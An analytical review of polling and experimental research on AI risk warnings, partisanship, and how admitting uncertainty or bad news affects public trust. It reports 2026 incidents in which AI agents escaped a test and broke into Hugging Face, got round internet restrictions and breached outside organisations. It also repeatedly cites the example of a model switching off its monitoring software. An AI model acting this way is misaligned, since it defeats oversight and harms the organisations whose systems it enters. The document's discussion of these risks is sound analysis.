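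The gap also seems to have begun opening before the summer's warnings. In polls that Fox News commissioned, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points between late 2023 and December 2025, but by 10 among Democrats and 13 among liberals. This timing is at most suggestive, but an experiment could separate the causes by giving people the same warning from a scientist, a Democrat or a Republican, with or without the president's reply.

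Democrats and Republicans still agree on much about AI. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) reports two-thirds support among both Democrats and Republicans for every AI proposal it tested, in nearly all the competitive states and districts it surveyed. Those proposals included regulating large-scale AI programs. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, have both called for federal action.

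Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI yet. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own. American opinion on AI is far less partisan than opinion on climate change, but it has started to divide along party lines. The partisan gaps are widest over how fast to develop AI and narrower over whether the government should keep control.

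### The founders who were listening

Opinion polls cannot test the claim that warnings sped up AI development, because the claim is about a handful of entrepreneurs. If a warning makes a thousand listeners slightly more careful but leads one of them to found an AI company, a survey will show the added caution but not the company's effect on AI development.

Accounts from several founders of AI companies support the claim that warnings about AI sped up its development. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. In February 2023, Altman posted on social media that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind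 get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has said he met Peter Thiel, one of its first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and have said they wanted to build a company more focused on safety.

These accounts deserve some suspicion, because Altman's post may have been partly a joke at a critic's expense, and a founder who explains his company as a response to danger sounds better than one who mentions money or fame. Still, the email was written before there was a company to defend, and the accounts support the same conclusion.

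It is unclear how much this affected the speed of AI development. Neural networks had already made striking progress in recognising images by 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in early 2014. Without OpenAI, its researchers might have gone to Google and worked with less competition, in which case the warnings accelerated AI. Or another company less interested in safety might have done the same things a year or two later. Neither possibility can be tested, and each side tends to choose the one that supports its argument.

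Even if the charge is true, it doesn't fit public warnings very well. Altman, Musk and Thiel encountered these ideas through conferences, blogs, books and private conversation, years before most people had heard of them. In 2015 they were the kind of well-connected people someone might have chosen for a private briefing. The history therefore counts at least as much against telling only influential audiences as against telling everyone. An ambitious person who hears in private that AI could decide the future can act on it before anyone else can object.

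### What slowed the companies

No leading laboratory announced the pause that the open letter of March 2023 requested. Kestin and Soares list GPT-5 and two generations of Anthropic's Claude among the models that companies released over the next few years. Yet in the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's poll of July 2023, 72% of respondents preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up.

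Three years later, Reuters/Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults on the subject, finishing on 20 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or gave no answer. By then, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. The poll can't show whether the companies' calls persuaded anyone. That would require comparing people who had heard them with similar people who hadn't, or asking the same question before and after. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but the margin of error was 3 points, so the rise could be noise.

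Support for slowing down also depends on what people think they would give up. In the same poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But opinion was split in Politico's poll, which mentioned slowing down and potentially falling behind. On its question about a pause, 48% were in favor, 31% against and 22% undecided. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China is important, so politicians could cite it in support of either goal.

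In 2023, a large part of the public wanted AI development to slow down, but the companies sped up. Several of them called for restraint in 2026, when public opinion was not very different, so something besides opinion must have changed.

The most obvious explanation is that the danger had become less hypothetical. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after another agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused more of its work and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic, whose models had breached three outside organisations during tests, suspended some of its riskier training for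 several weeks. The reasons the companies gave concerned their own systems and controls, not public opinion.

It is less clear what prompted the call for a wider slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to pace its work. A Bloomberg article in Claims Journal attributes this to fears fuelled by the security breaches. The Blaze attributes it to several current and former Anthropic employees, who had been warning that AI could kill everyone. Both may be right, since the employees spoke after the breaches. People had heard such warnings for years, but may have found them harder to dismiss once an AI system had done something of the kind the warnings described.

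The early warnings may also have taught companies how to interpret what happened. An engineer who has never heard of an AI system escaping human control might treat a break-in by software agents as an embarrassing bug, fix it and carry on, while one who has spent years arguing about loss of control might stop the training run. That would be an important effect, but it would have worked through specialists, and nobody has measured it.

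Governments have done less. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill, which left state rules possible. Eichen and colleagues note that the vote matched public opinion but don't claim that opinion caused it. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of several AI companies agreed on outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls, both voluntary, instead of new federal rules. Meanwhile, investment in AI continued, with Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planning in March to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

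### Which premises of delay survive

The case for delaying warnings is weakest in its prediction that the news would overwhelm the public. In 2023, more than half of Americans already thought AI could threaten civilisation, and they went on with their lives. Anyone who still wants to withhold a warning for the public's own good needs evidence of a subtler harm than panic, such as lasting despair, and nobody has yet produced that evidence for AI.

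Advocates of delaying public warnings were closer to the truth about public pressure being blunt. People want AI to stay under human control and to develop more slowly, but majority support for slowing down lasted three years without producing a binding federal law, and it weakens when pollsters mention falling behind. A law would not necessarily have had a better chance if the public had never heard the warning.

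The risk of politicisation has gained some support as a reason for caution about public warnings. Several recent polls show a gap between the parties, and it might grow. But experts who keep quiet to avoid a partisan fight can't stop a president from starting one, and if he does, the only people speaking may be politicians. The narrower practical lesson is that people giving warnings have reason to find messengers in both parties.

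There is some historical support for the worry that warnings inspire new AI companies, but the size of the effect is unknown, and the people involved heard the arguments long before the general public did. The incidents of 2026 have made the warnings look less foolish than Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh feared in 2023, but they were not the catastrophe that people had warned about, so the harm from a false alarm could still come.

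## Whether admitting bad news or uncertainty lowers trust

People who warn the public about AI have to decide how much uncertainty to admit, and companies have to decide whether to publish unwelcome test results. Many professionals expect such admissions to damage them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) gives several examples. A report from the US National Academies warned that people may attribute uncertainty to poor science, journalists regularly leave it out of their stories, and doctors fear that it will confuse their patients.

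Researchers have tested whether admitting bad news or uncertainty lowers trust, using messages about official statistics, vaccines and nuclear power. Participants rated each message and its sender immediately after reading it, so the results show only the immediate effect of an admission. A different kind of experiment is needed to find out how people react when they later learn that someone withheld information.

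### Uncertainty about a number

van der Bles and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people, followed by a fifth experiment on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some read only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how far they trusted the number and, separately, how far they trusted the people who had written the report.

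Researchers usually express the size of such an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around the average. By convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. With an effect of 0.2, someone picked at random from the higher-scoring group would give a higher rating than someone picked from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the message made no difference. Combining their four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found these effects:

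| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure with a numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not statistically significant) |
| Explicit statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

It is reasonable to trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain. But giving a range left trust in the source almost unchanged, and that trust matters more to someone deciding whether to speak.

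This was true even when the range was very wide. In the third experiment, a text written like a news article said that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Readers who saw the range trusted the civil servants responsible for the figures about as much as readers who didn't. But those who saw it may not have realized how uncertain the figure was. In the second experiment, people rated the number as about equally uncertain when the researchers halved or doubled the range, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with.

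van der Bles and colleagues suggest that stating uncertainty precisely makes it look less like incompetence. A range also tells readers more. Someone who learns that a figure lies between two limits knows roughly how wrong it could be, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" leaves her to guess. The experiments therefore can't show whether people object to words as such or to having so little to go on. Milder wording didn't solve the problem. Adding the word "estimated" cost no trust, but people who read it thought the number just as certain as those who hadn't.

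People reacted similarly when the subject was contentious. The fourth experiment, on a national sample of the British public, used figures for migration from the European Union. People who disliked immigration trusted the numbers and the civil servants less to begin with, but admitting uncertainty affected them much as it affected everyone else.

In the fifth experiment, the BBC randomly showed visitors to its website one of three versions of a news story on 15 October 2019, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who read that unemployment was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", thought the figure less certain than those who read only "3.9%", but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much. These readers had chosen to take a survey and already thought highly of the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7 on average. Reporting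 uncertainty might lower trust in a less trusting audience.

All these numbers described the past or present. A company that reports how often its model switched off the monitoring software in tests is in a similar position to a statistics office. But a researcher who puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in five is making a forecast, and van der Bles and colleagues note that people are generally averse to uncertainty when making decisions about the future. She shouldn't invent a range to sound more credible, because a precise figure can still be unfounded, as Arthur Compton's was for the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

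### Doubt out of proportion to the evidence

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed what its website said about vaccines and autism. The old text said clearly that there was no link, in agreement with a large body of research. The new text said studies had not ruled out a link. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), published in *Science*, reports an experiment on the change. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, the social psychologist Robert Böhm and his colleagues divided 2,989 American adults into three groups, which read the old text, the new text or neither.

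People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated, trusted the CDC less, and were more prone to conspiratorial thinking. The effect was similar regardless of their politics. At first sight, this is strong evidence that admitting uncertainty lowers trust.

But the new text also claimed that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Anyone who believed this had a reason to distrust the CDC, itself a health authority, whether or not uncertainty bothered them. The text also overstated the doubt, and no group read an accurate account of whatever small uncertainty remained. The experiment shows that the new text damaged trust, but not what an honest statement of uncertainty would have done. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that the researchers did not consider their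 results an argument against openness. They wanted officials to express uncertainty in proportion to the evidence.

Experts disagree widely about catastrophic AI risk, which makes it harder to convey the uncertainty without overstating or understating it. Still, a researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is 20% can show how her view compares with other researchers' by adding that the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%.

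### Telling people what counts against a proposal

Officials who want people to accept a vaccine or a power station have to decide whether to mention the drawbacks and uncertainties. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, took official texts written to persuade and rewrote them to inform. The new versions covered risks as well as benefits, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings.

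In April 2021, researchers tested texts about COVID-19 vaccines on unvaccinated British adults under 50. The main comparison involved 1,959 people. The persuasive text, adapted from the National Health Service website, encouraged readers to get vaccinated and called the vaccines "safe and effective". The balanced text presented vaccination as the reader's own choice. It gave results from a typical clinical trial, including how often common side effects occurred, and said that nobody knew how long immunity would last.

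On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the trustworthiness of the balanced text's producers at 5.28 on average and that of the persuasive text's producers at 5.16, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two groups were also about equally willing to be vaccinated.

A second study asked 1,034 British adults about building a new nuclear power station. This time people trusted the producers of the balanced text more, rating them 4.63, compared with 4.35 for the producers of the persuasive text, an effect size of 0.20. But readers of the persuasive text supported the power station more. Kerr and colleagues had not measured support beforehand, so the persuasive text may have raised support, the balanced text may have lowered it, or both.

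The two studies probably had different results because their audiences differed. Most people in the first study already believed that the vaccines were safe and effective, and which text they read made little difference to them. In both studies, people with neutral or negative views found the balanced text and its producers more trustworthy. Those with negative views also mentally argued against it less. Only the 14% or so with the most favourable views of vaccines trusted the persuasive text slightly more, and they trusted both texts a great deal. If officials simplify their message to win over doubters, those doubters may be the people who like it least.

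The doubters include people who are afraid of AI when an AI company says its model is safe, and people who think the danger is science fiction when a campaigner says AI could kill everyone. The studies are more relevant to the company because both original texts promoted a technology. A campaigner might also gain credibility with sceptics by explaining why some researchers think the risk is low, but Kerr and colleagues didn't test any warnings.

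The studies also didn't compare disclosure with silence. Even the persuasive vaccine text listed minor side effects and said that serious ones, such as blood clots, were extremely rare. The balanced texts changed several things at once, so the studies can't show which changes earned trust in the nuclear case.

### Bad news and vague reassurance

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested reassurance more directly in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. They registered their plans in advance and ran experiments on more than 13,000 people, half American and half Danish. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about vaccines, while others read open messages that described a vaccine's good or bad features.

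Openness about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to accept it, but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it reduced trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

In these experiments, vague messages about vaccine side effects lowered trust in the authorities and didn't raise acceptance of the vaccine. Officials who are tempted to play down side effects usually expect that being less honest will get more people vaccinated. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* claims that vague messages lower acceptance, but the paper claims only that they don't raise it. The university's article also quotes Petersen as saying that "openness ensures long-term trust". That is plausible, but the experiments measured people's reactions to the messages rather than their trust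 years later.

Petersen thinks vague messages fail because they make people uncertain and make them suspect they're being misled. If so, vagueness should do less damage when the audience doesn't know anything is missing. Most people know that vaccines can have side effects and may notice when an official doesn't mention them, but a hospital buying an AI model may never have heard that models sometimes interfere with monitoring software, so it might not notice the omission. The vaccine experiments are therefore weaker evidence that vagueness fails when a danger is unfamiliar.

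### Why acceptance can fall while trust rises

Acceptance, or willingness to do what a message recommends, rose or fell separately from trust in several of these experiments.

| Message | Trust in the source | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced rather than persuasive text on vaccines (Kerr and colleagues) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Balanced rather than persuasive text on nuclear power (Kerr and colleagues) | Higher | Lower |
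| Openness about a vaccine's bad features (Petersen and colleagues) | Higher | Lower |
| Vague reassurance about a vaccine (Petersen and colleagues) | Lower | No higher |
| Overstated doubt about vaccines and autism (CIDRAP) | Lower | Lower |

People's trust in a health authority depends partly on whether they think it would tell them if something were wrong. When the authority admits that a vaccine has a side effect, it gives them a reason to trust it, even though the side effect is also a reason to hesitate about the vaccine.

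A used-car sale works in the same way. Suppose a buyer thinks that 40% of cars of a certain model have a worn gearbox, and that half of all sellers would admit it while the other half would always say the gearbox was fine. If the seller admits that it is worn, she learns that the car has the fault and that he is honest. She may well not buy the car, but she has more reason to believe what he says about the brakes.

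If he says the gearbox is fine, the chance she gives to its being worn falls from 40% to 25%. But the chance she gives to his being honest also falls, from 50% to about 38%, because a dishonest seller always says this and an honest one says it only when it is true. Reassurance has even less effect on a suspicious buyer. If she thinks only one seller in ten would admit the fault, the same answer lowers her estimate that the gearbox is worn only from 40% to 37.5%.

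This may be partly why vague reassurance did so little for the health authorities. It could also apply to AI companies, because most Americans already expect scientists to hide findings that hurt the organisation running the study. People who expect this would expect a company to say its tests found nothing wrong, whether or not that was true.

Whether lower acceptance is bad depends on what people are declining. The COVID-19 vaccines were effective at preventing serious disease, so people who refused them because of a rare side effect could come to harm. But if an AI model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, a hospital that learns this and doesn't buy the model may be making the right decision, because its patients may be safer. The company selling the model has a reason to keep quiet, since disclosure loses it the sale.

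Petersen describes the hesitation that follows honest bad news as "reason-based". Someone who hesitates because she knows about a side effect can still listen to the argument that the vaccine is worth having, and she now trusts the authority making it more. Like the health authorities, a campaigner who admits that her forecast about AI could be wrong might earn more trust but persuade fewer people to support the law she wants.

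### When the fault is the speaker's own

An AI company that reports a dangerous fault in its model is admitting something about its own work, so listeners may conclude that it is careless as well as honest. By contrast, the seller in the example didn't make the gearbox, statisticians don't cause unemployment, and the health authorities were recommending vaccines that other organisations had developed.

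In earlier research that van der Bles and colleagues discuss, Paul Slovic and Branden Johnson found signs that admitting uncertainty made a government agency seem honest, but that this did not appear to outweigh people's concerns about its competence. Since trust depends on both qualities, an admission can make an agency seem more honest but less competent.

Psychologists have studied admissions of fault in their own field, where many published findings did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. *No harm in being self-corrective* reports that the public found researchers more trustworthy and credible when they criticised themselves and intended to reform. But it also describes two earlier studies of trust in psychology as a whole. In one, neither more transparency nor an explanation of the replication crisis changed people's trust. In the other, trust fell after people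 learned about proposed reforms.

To explain that second result, the researchers suggested that people might have been unpleasantly surprised to learn that the reforms were not already normal practice, or might have found them too weak. The text on the reforms also began with the failed replications, while the other texts began with the history of psychology, so some readers may have been reacting to the failures. An AI company could cause the same surprise by announcing after an incident that it will start recording everything its models do, because customers would learn that it wasn't doing so before.

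These findings could also mean that people give credit to the person making an admission but think less of the field. A psychologist who says her study was weak seems honest, but she has also told the public that psychologists publish weak studies. If the same is true of AI, a company that publishes its failures could improve its own reputation while damaging its competitors'. Those competitors would then have a reason to discourage it from publishing them, even if openness was good for the company and the public.

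### Hyde's transparency paradox

In *Lying increases trust in science*, the philosopher Byron Hyde (2025) argues that honesty often reduces trust. He describes a "transparency paradox" in which trust in science requires transparency, yet being transparent about science reduces trust in it. His explanation is that openness about good news raises trust, while openness about bad news lowers it. An institution that cared only about being trusted would therefore always report good news, even if it had to lie.

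In Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less*, Hyde calls the "noble lie" a fake solution. He thinks the real problem is that many people believe in a "storybook" version of science, in which scientists are always impartial and never make mistakes. They lose trust when they discover ordinary imperfections, even if the scientists have done nothing wrong. He recommends teaching the public how science works, including its limits, its biases and its need for funding.

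Neither of Hyde's main examples shows how people respond when someone chooses to admit bad news. The first is a set of American rules from 2013 that require drug and device companies to tell the government what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the payments. Hyde describes the rules as making doctors tell their patients about such ties, and says that people then began to trust doctors less. But patients could learn about the money without their doctor admitting anything, and trust may also have fallen for other reasons. The second example is the release of climate scientists' emails in 2009, which involved hacking rather than voluntary disclosure.

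Experiments that test Hyde's general rule give it little support. Petersen and colleagues found that openness about a vaccine's bad features raised trust, the opposite of what Hyde predicts. The small loss of trust after a source explicitly stated uncertainty in words is closer to his view, but it nearly disappeared when the source gave a range. In *Political polarization of trust in science*, Hyde (2026) also cites some contrary evidence, from research in which patients sometimes took a doctor's disclosure of a conflict of interest as a sign of honesty or expertise and trusted the doctor more.

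His point about expectations is more convincing. An admission should lower trust more when the audience expected perfection, which fits the reaction to psychology's reforms. But an AI company may have less of this kind of trust to lose than a doctor, because Americans already trust AI scientists less than scientists in general. People who already expect problems may be less disappointed by one, though a serious enough problem could still shock them.

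Teaching people the methods and limits of science might help those who expect too much of it, but it would be slow. Hyde (2026), in *Patients might distrust honest doctors*, admits that there is currently little evidence for his model of how misunderstanding affects trust, and notes that the Royal Society recommended similar teaching some 40 years ago. In the meantime, he recommends that doctors use deliberately hedged language and set realistic expectations, within a compassionate relationship with the patient. The experiments on statistics give some reason to doubt the advice about hedging, because readers overlooked a mild hedge such as "estimated" and trusted the source somewhat less when the hedge was more explicit. A doctor who knows the likely range of outcomes would probably do better to give it.

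Hyde's comparison between good and bad news also doesn't match the choice most speakers face. People will probably think better of an authority that can truthfully report a harmless vaccine than of one that has to report a side effect. But an official who has learned of a side effect can only disclose it, say something vague or lie. Petersen and colleagues found that disclosure earned more trust than vagueness. A convincing lie might earn even more, but as Hyde points out, it works only if nobody finds out.

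## What happens to trust when people learn that something was held back

Researchers use two-stage experiments to measure how trust changes when a source's claim turns out to be wrong. They give people a message and ask how much they trust the source, then give them information that contradicts the message and ask again. By varying the first message, they can see which wording leaves people trusting the source more after the contradiction.

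Later research often contradicts what doctors have told patients. Brown, de Barra and Earp (2022), in *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness*, cite a review of 363 papers that re-examined new medical practices. In 40% of them, the new practice was no better than what doctors had done before. Anyone who describes a treatment with complete confidence therefore runs a fair risk of being proved wrong. Brown and her colleagues think doctors should be open about how weak much of the evidence is, and they are not convinced by the objection that this would undermine trust in medicine.

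### A vaccine less effective than promised

In an experiment in November 2020, before most people knew how well the first COVID-19 vaccines worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government health official announcing a new vaccine on the news (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). One group read that the vaccine was "60% effective" and had a very good chance of working for them. They also read that it would cut infections significantly and that the government would be able to lift its restrictions.

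The other group read that the vaccine was "between 50% and 70% effective", that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things nobody knew about the vaccine yet. In this version, the official only hoped that infections would fall and said that the restrictions might end.

Everyone rated their trust in the official on a scale from 1 to 5. They then imagined looking up the most reliable research a week later and finding that the vaccine's effectiveness was closer to 40%. Afterward, they answered the same questions again.

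After the announcement, people who had read "60% effective" trusted the official as much as people who had read a range. The bad news lowered trust in both groups, but it fell further among those who had read "60% effective", leaving them 0.34 standard deviations below the others. A random person from the group that read the range would be more trusting than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 65%.

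The official who admitted uncertainty also lost trust. The test statistics imply that the admission prevented roughly a third of the loss, so most of it came from the bad news itself.

40% is well below the lower end of the range, so the official was not protected by having been right. The range may have helped by preparing people for the figure to change. But the confident official had also promised more, including an end to the restrictions, and people may have resented that. The two announcements differed in so many ways that the experiment can't show whether the range, the explanation or the more modest promises made the difference.

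Willingness to be vaccinated also fell more among people who had read "60% effective", but the difference between the two groups' final answers could be due to chance. In earlier work on investment forecasts, the same researchers found that people thought an adviser less trustworthy if he had ignored uncertainty and been wrong, but they did not pull out of the investment. In both cases, people seem to have blamed the person who made the claim more than the vaccine or the investment.

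### Bad news that people had reason to expect

In a larger experiment, reported in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns surveyed 2,165 British adults on 22 December 2020. Some read only a manufacturer's best estimate that a vaccine was 90% effective. Others also read that the true level was very likely between 83% and 97%, and some of these also read why nobody could be exact. After some unrelated questions, they all imagined that the vaccine had been in use for a few months and that the manufacturer now put its effectiveness at 83%, just inside the range that some of them had seen.

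People who had seen the range were more willing to take the vaccine after the update, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, or by 0.21 if they had also read the explanation. Other participants read instead about serious side effects, which were estimated at 2 in 10,000, with a range of 1 to 6, and then updated to 6. Among these participants, the difference was in the same direction but not quite statistically significant. Stedtnitz and colleagues did not measure trust in the manufacturer after the update, so their results add to the evidence on acceptance but not on trust.

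When asked about the update, 84% of those who had seen only the 90% estimate said the vaccine was less effective than they had expected, compared with 61% of those who had also seen the range. The range prepared some people for the update, but most who saw the range were still disappointed, even though it included the updated figure.

A statement that there is no danger is closer to what an AI company might say about its model. Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested such a statement on 800 people in *When evidence changes*. A fictitious health authority announced that there was no link between a new vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle. It either mentioned no uncertainty, mentioned uncertainty without explaining it, or mentioned uncertainty and gave one of two reasons for it. Participants then learned that new data had shown a link. The authority lost less trust if it had mentioned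 uncertainty at the start, and explaining the uncertainty did not appear to do harm.

In all three experiments, admitting uncertainty did little harm to trust at first and softened the reaction to later bad news. A wider review supports the first finding. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. In 23 of them, it made no clear difference. If admitting uncertainty does not lower trust on average and helps when a claim turns out to be wrong, a source that might be wrong should usually admit it.

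But all three two-stage experiments were about COVID-19 vaccines, and participants had to imagine the weeks or months between the claim and its correction. In reality, many people would forget what the official had said and might not notice the contradiction, although journalists would probably remind some of them. In Undark's interview *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication*, Charlotte Dries called her experiment "very artificial" and agreed that it needed repeating with older, less educated people. She thought more openness could plausibly have prevented some of the loss of trust during the pandemic, but said her study could not show this.

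A researcher who warns about AI may have to repeat an uncertain forecast for many years. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), who reviewed research on health communication in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, knew of no studies on whether expressing uncertainty repeatedly affects trust. They also report that people often react badly when the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts, as it does with catastrophic AI risk. In one experiment, conflicting messages about red meat and cancer lowered trust in scientists more when researchers or their evidence disagreed than when a single source changed its guidance.

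The few studies of forecasts have mixed results. According to Batteux and colleagues, people who learned of a terrorist attack found intelligence forecasters more credible and less blameworthy if the forecasters had acknowledged uncertainty. But after an unlikely geological event, there was no evidence that forecasters who had sounded certain lost more credibility than those who hadn't.

### What people remember from the pandemic

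Governments took different approaches to uncertainty in 2020, which allows a rough comparison outside the laboratory. According to *National health governance, science and the media*, German politicians repeatedly stressed how little information they had, while the British and Swedish authorities claimed to base their approach on science and evidence. Between the first and second waves of infection, average confidence in the government's response fell by 0.73 points in Britain and 0.36 in Germany. That difference fits the pattern in the experiments, but confidence fell by only 0.14 points in Sweden, even though people there considered it inappropriate to communicate uncertainty because it might frighten the public. The three countries also differed in their restrictions, death rates and politicians, so the comparison is weak evidence for either side.

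*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues, 2024) reports a German survey, conducted between December 2022 and February 2023, of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccination. About a third said that what politicians and scientists told them had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general, and most of that third thought that information had been missing.

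| Reported effect of official communication | Share of the 763 | Thought information was missing | Found the communication incomprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sceptical about vaccines | 35% | 61% | 91% |
| No change | 53% | 36% | 77% |
| More open-minded | 12% | 37% | 26% |

Of those who thought something was missing, 42% ranked detailed figures on side effects first. People who had become more sceptical and found the communication incomprehensible most often complained that official claims had not matched reality. Almost as many said they had first heard that the vaccine was 90% effective and later saw vaccinated people get infected.

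These answers show what hesitant people blame for their scepticism, which may not be what caused it. Someone who already distrusted vaccines could judge the official messages more harshly in hindsight. Wegwarth and colleagues did not survey people who were confident about the vaccine, and many of them may also have thought the information was incomplete.

One result also counts against the idea that hesitant people simply wanted the full facts. Participants ranked four messages about a vaccine by how trustworthy they seemed, and 28% put the message with clear figures for both benefits and harms first, while 29% chose a message that gave only the 90% effectiveness figure. People may resent an omission only when they discover it later, not when they compare messages side by side, or many may have found the simpler message easier to understand.

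### A mistake or a secret

None of the two-stage experiments tested what happens when people discover a secret. The official who announced "60% effective" was overconfident, but nobody told participants that he had known the real figure and hidden it, so they could reasonably have concluded that he had made a mistake.

Stedtnitz and colleagues checked this in a later survey by asking people why the manufacturer had changed its figure. In the version about side effects, 77% thought the original figure had been the manufacturer's best guess, and only 8% thought the manufacturer had exaggerated to sell more vaccine. In the version about effectiveness, 81% said they didn't know. The difference is puzzling because the two questions were so similar, but few people suspected a lie in either version.

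The used car example helps explain why the difference between a mistake and a secret matters. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller is as likely to be honest as dishonest. A dishonest seller always says the gearbox is fine, while an honest one says so about a worn gearbox only if he has missed the fault. The seller says it is fine, she buys the car, and the gearbox turns out to be worn. If an honest seller would miss this fault half the time, her estimate of the chance that he is honest should fall from 50% to 33%. If an honest seller would miss it only one time in ten, it should fall to 9%. If she finds a message in which he jokes about the gearbox, showing that he knew about the fault, it should fall to zero.

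How much trust a source loses therefore depends on whether people can believe it didn't know. If the source admitted uncertainty, an innocent mistake is easier to believe. A document proving that it knew leaves no innocent explanation. The vaccine experiments included no such proof, so they probably understate the damage from discovered concealment, although no experiment has measured by how much.

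Sometimes the source itself reveals that something was held back. Wegwarth and colleagues describe how Anthony Fauci, the US president's chief medical adviser, gradually raised his estimate of the share of people who needed to be vaccinated to stop COVID-19 spreading, from 60–70% to 85%. He later explained that his earlier figures had partly reflected what he felt the public was ready to accept. His explanation changes how people should interpret his earlier statements, because he had designed them to persuade as well as to inform.

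Official documents with blacked-out passages come closer to concealment, because readers can see that something was withheld. In *Classified or Coverup?* (2016), Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues ran two experiments using documents meant to refute a conspiracy theory about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded near New York in 1996. People who read a document with passages made to look blacked out believed the conspiracy theory more than people who read the same document without them. The black bars hid nothing of substance, so readers were responding to the appearance of concealment.

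Similarly, Nyhan (2016) argues that withholding the "28 pages", a classified section of a congressional report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, fuelled claims that the US government was suppressing evidence of Saudi involvement.

This is a warning for anyone who writes publicly about the dangers of AI but withholds the details. When the researcher in the earlier example publishes her paper without the questions that elicit nerve agent instructions, a suspicious reader may imagine that she left out something worse. She could reduce the suspicion by saying what kind of material she removed and why, and by letting an independent expert inspect it. The experiments didn't test either remedy, and they measured belief in a conspiracy theory rather than trust in whoever released the document. A conspiracy theory also suggests to readers what the black bars might hide, which a technical paper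 may not.

### Owning up before someone else does

An organisation with something to hide can tell people itself or hope that nobody finds out. Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone discloses a fact about themselves before an accuser can. Experimenters usually describe the same wrongdoing to every participant but vary who reveals it. According to Guyer, Lawrence and Fabrigar, research shows that people who confess first seem more trustworthy, credible or expert than people exposed by a third party.

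Detailed confessions work best, but an organisation can't give details before it knows what went wrong. Guyer and his co-authors found, in one main experiment and five supplementary ones, that explaining why one was confessing also improved one's reputation. As a partial solution, a company could explain its reasons for confessing on the first day of an investigation.

*Softening the blow* (2013), however, describes three experiments in which self-disclosure helped companies that already had a poor reputation but made no difference to those with a good one. This fits the reasoning in the car example and suggests that many people's distrust of AI developers could make honesty more valuable to those developers.

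The kind of wrongdoing seems to matter too. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* found that when a brand had done something immoral, disclosing it preserved consumers' trust better than exposure by a third party. When the problem was a harmful product, disclosure had no such advantage. An AI company that admits its model switches off monitoring software is reporting a product fault, so it might gain little by disclosing it before someone else does. But if the company hides the fault from a hospital that uses the model and someone reveals this later, it faces a moral scandal as well as a faulty product.

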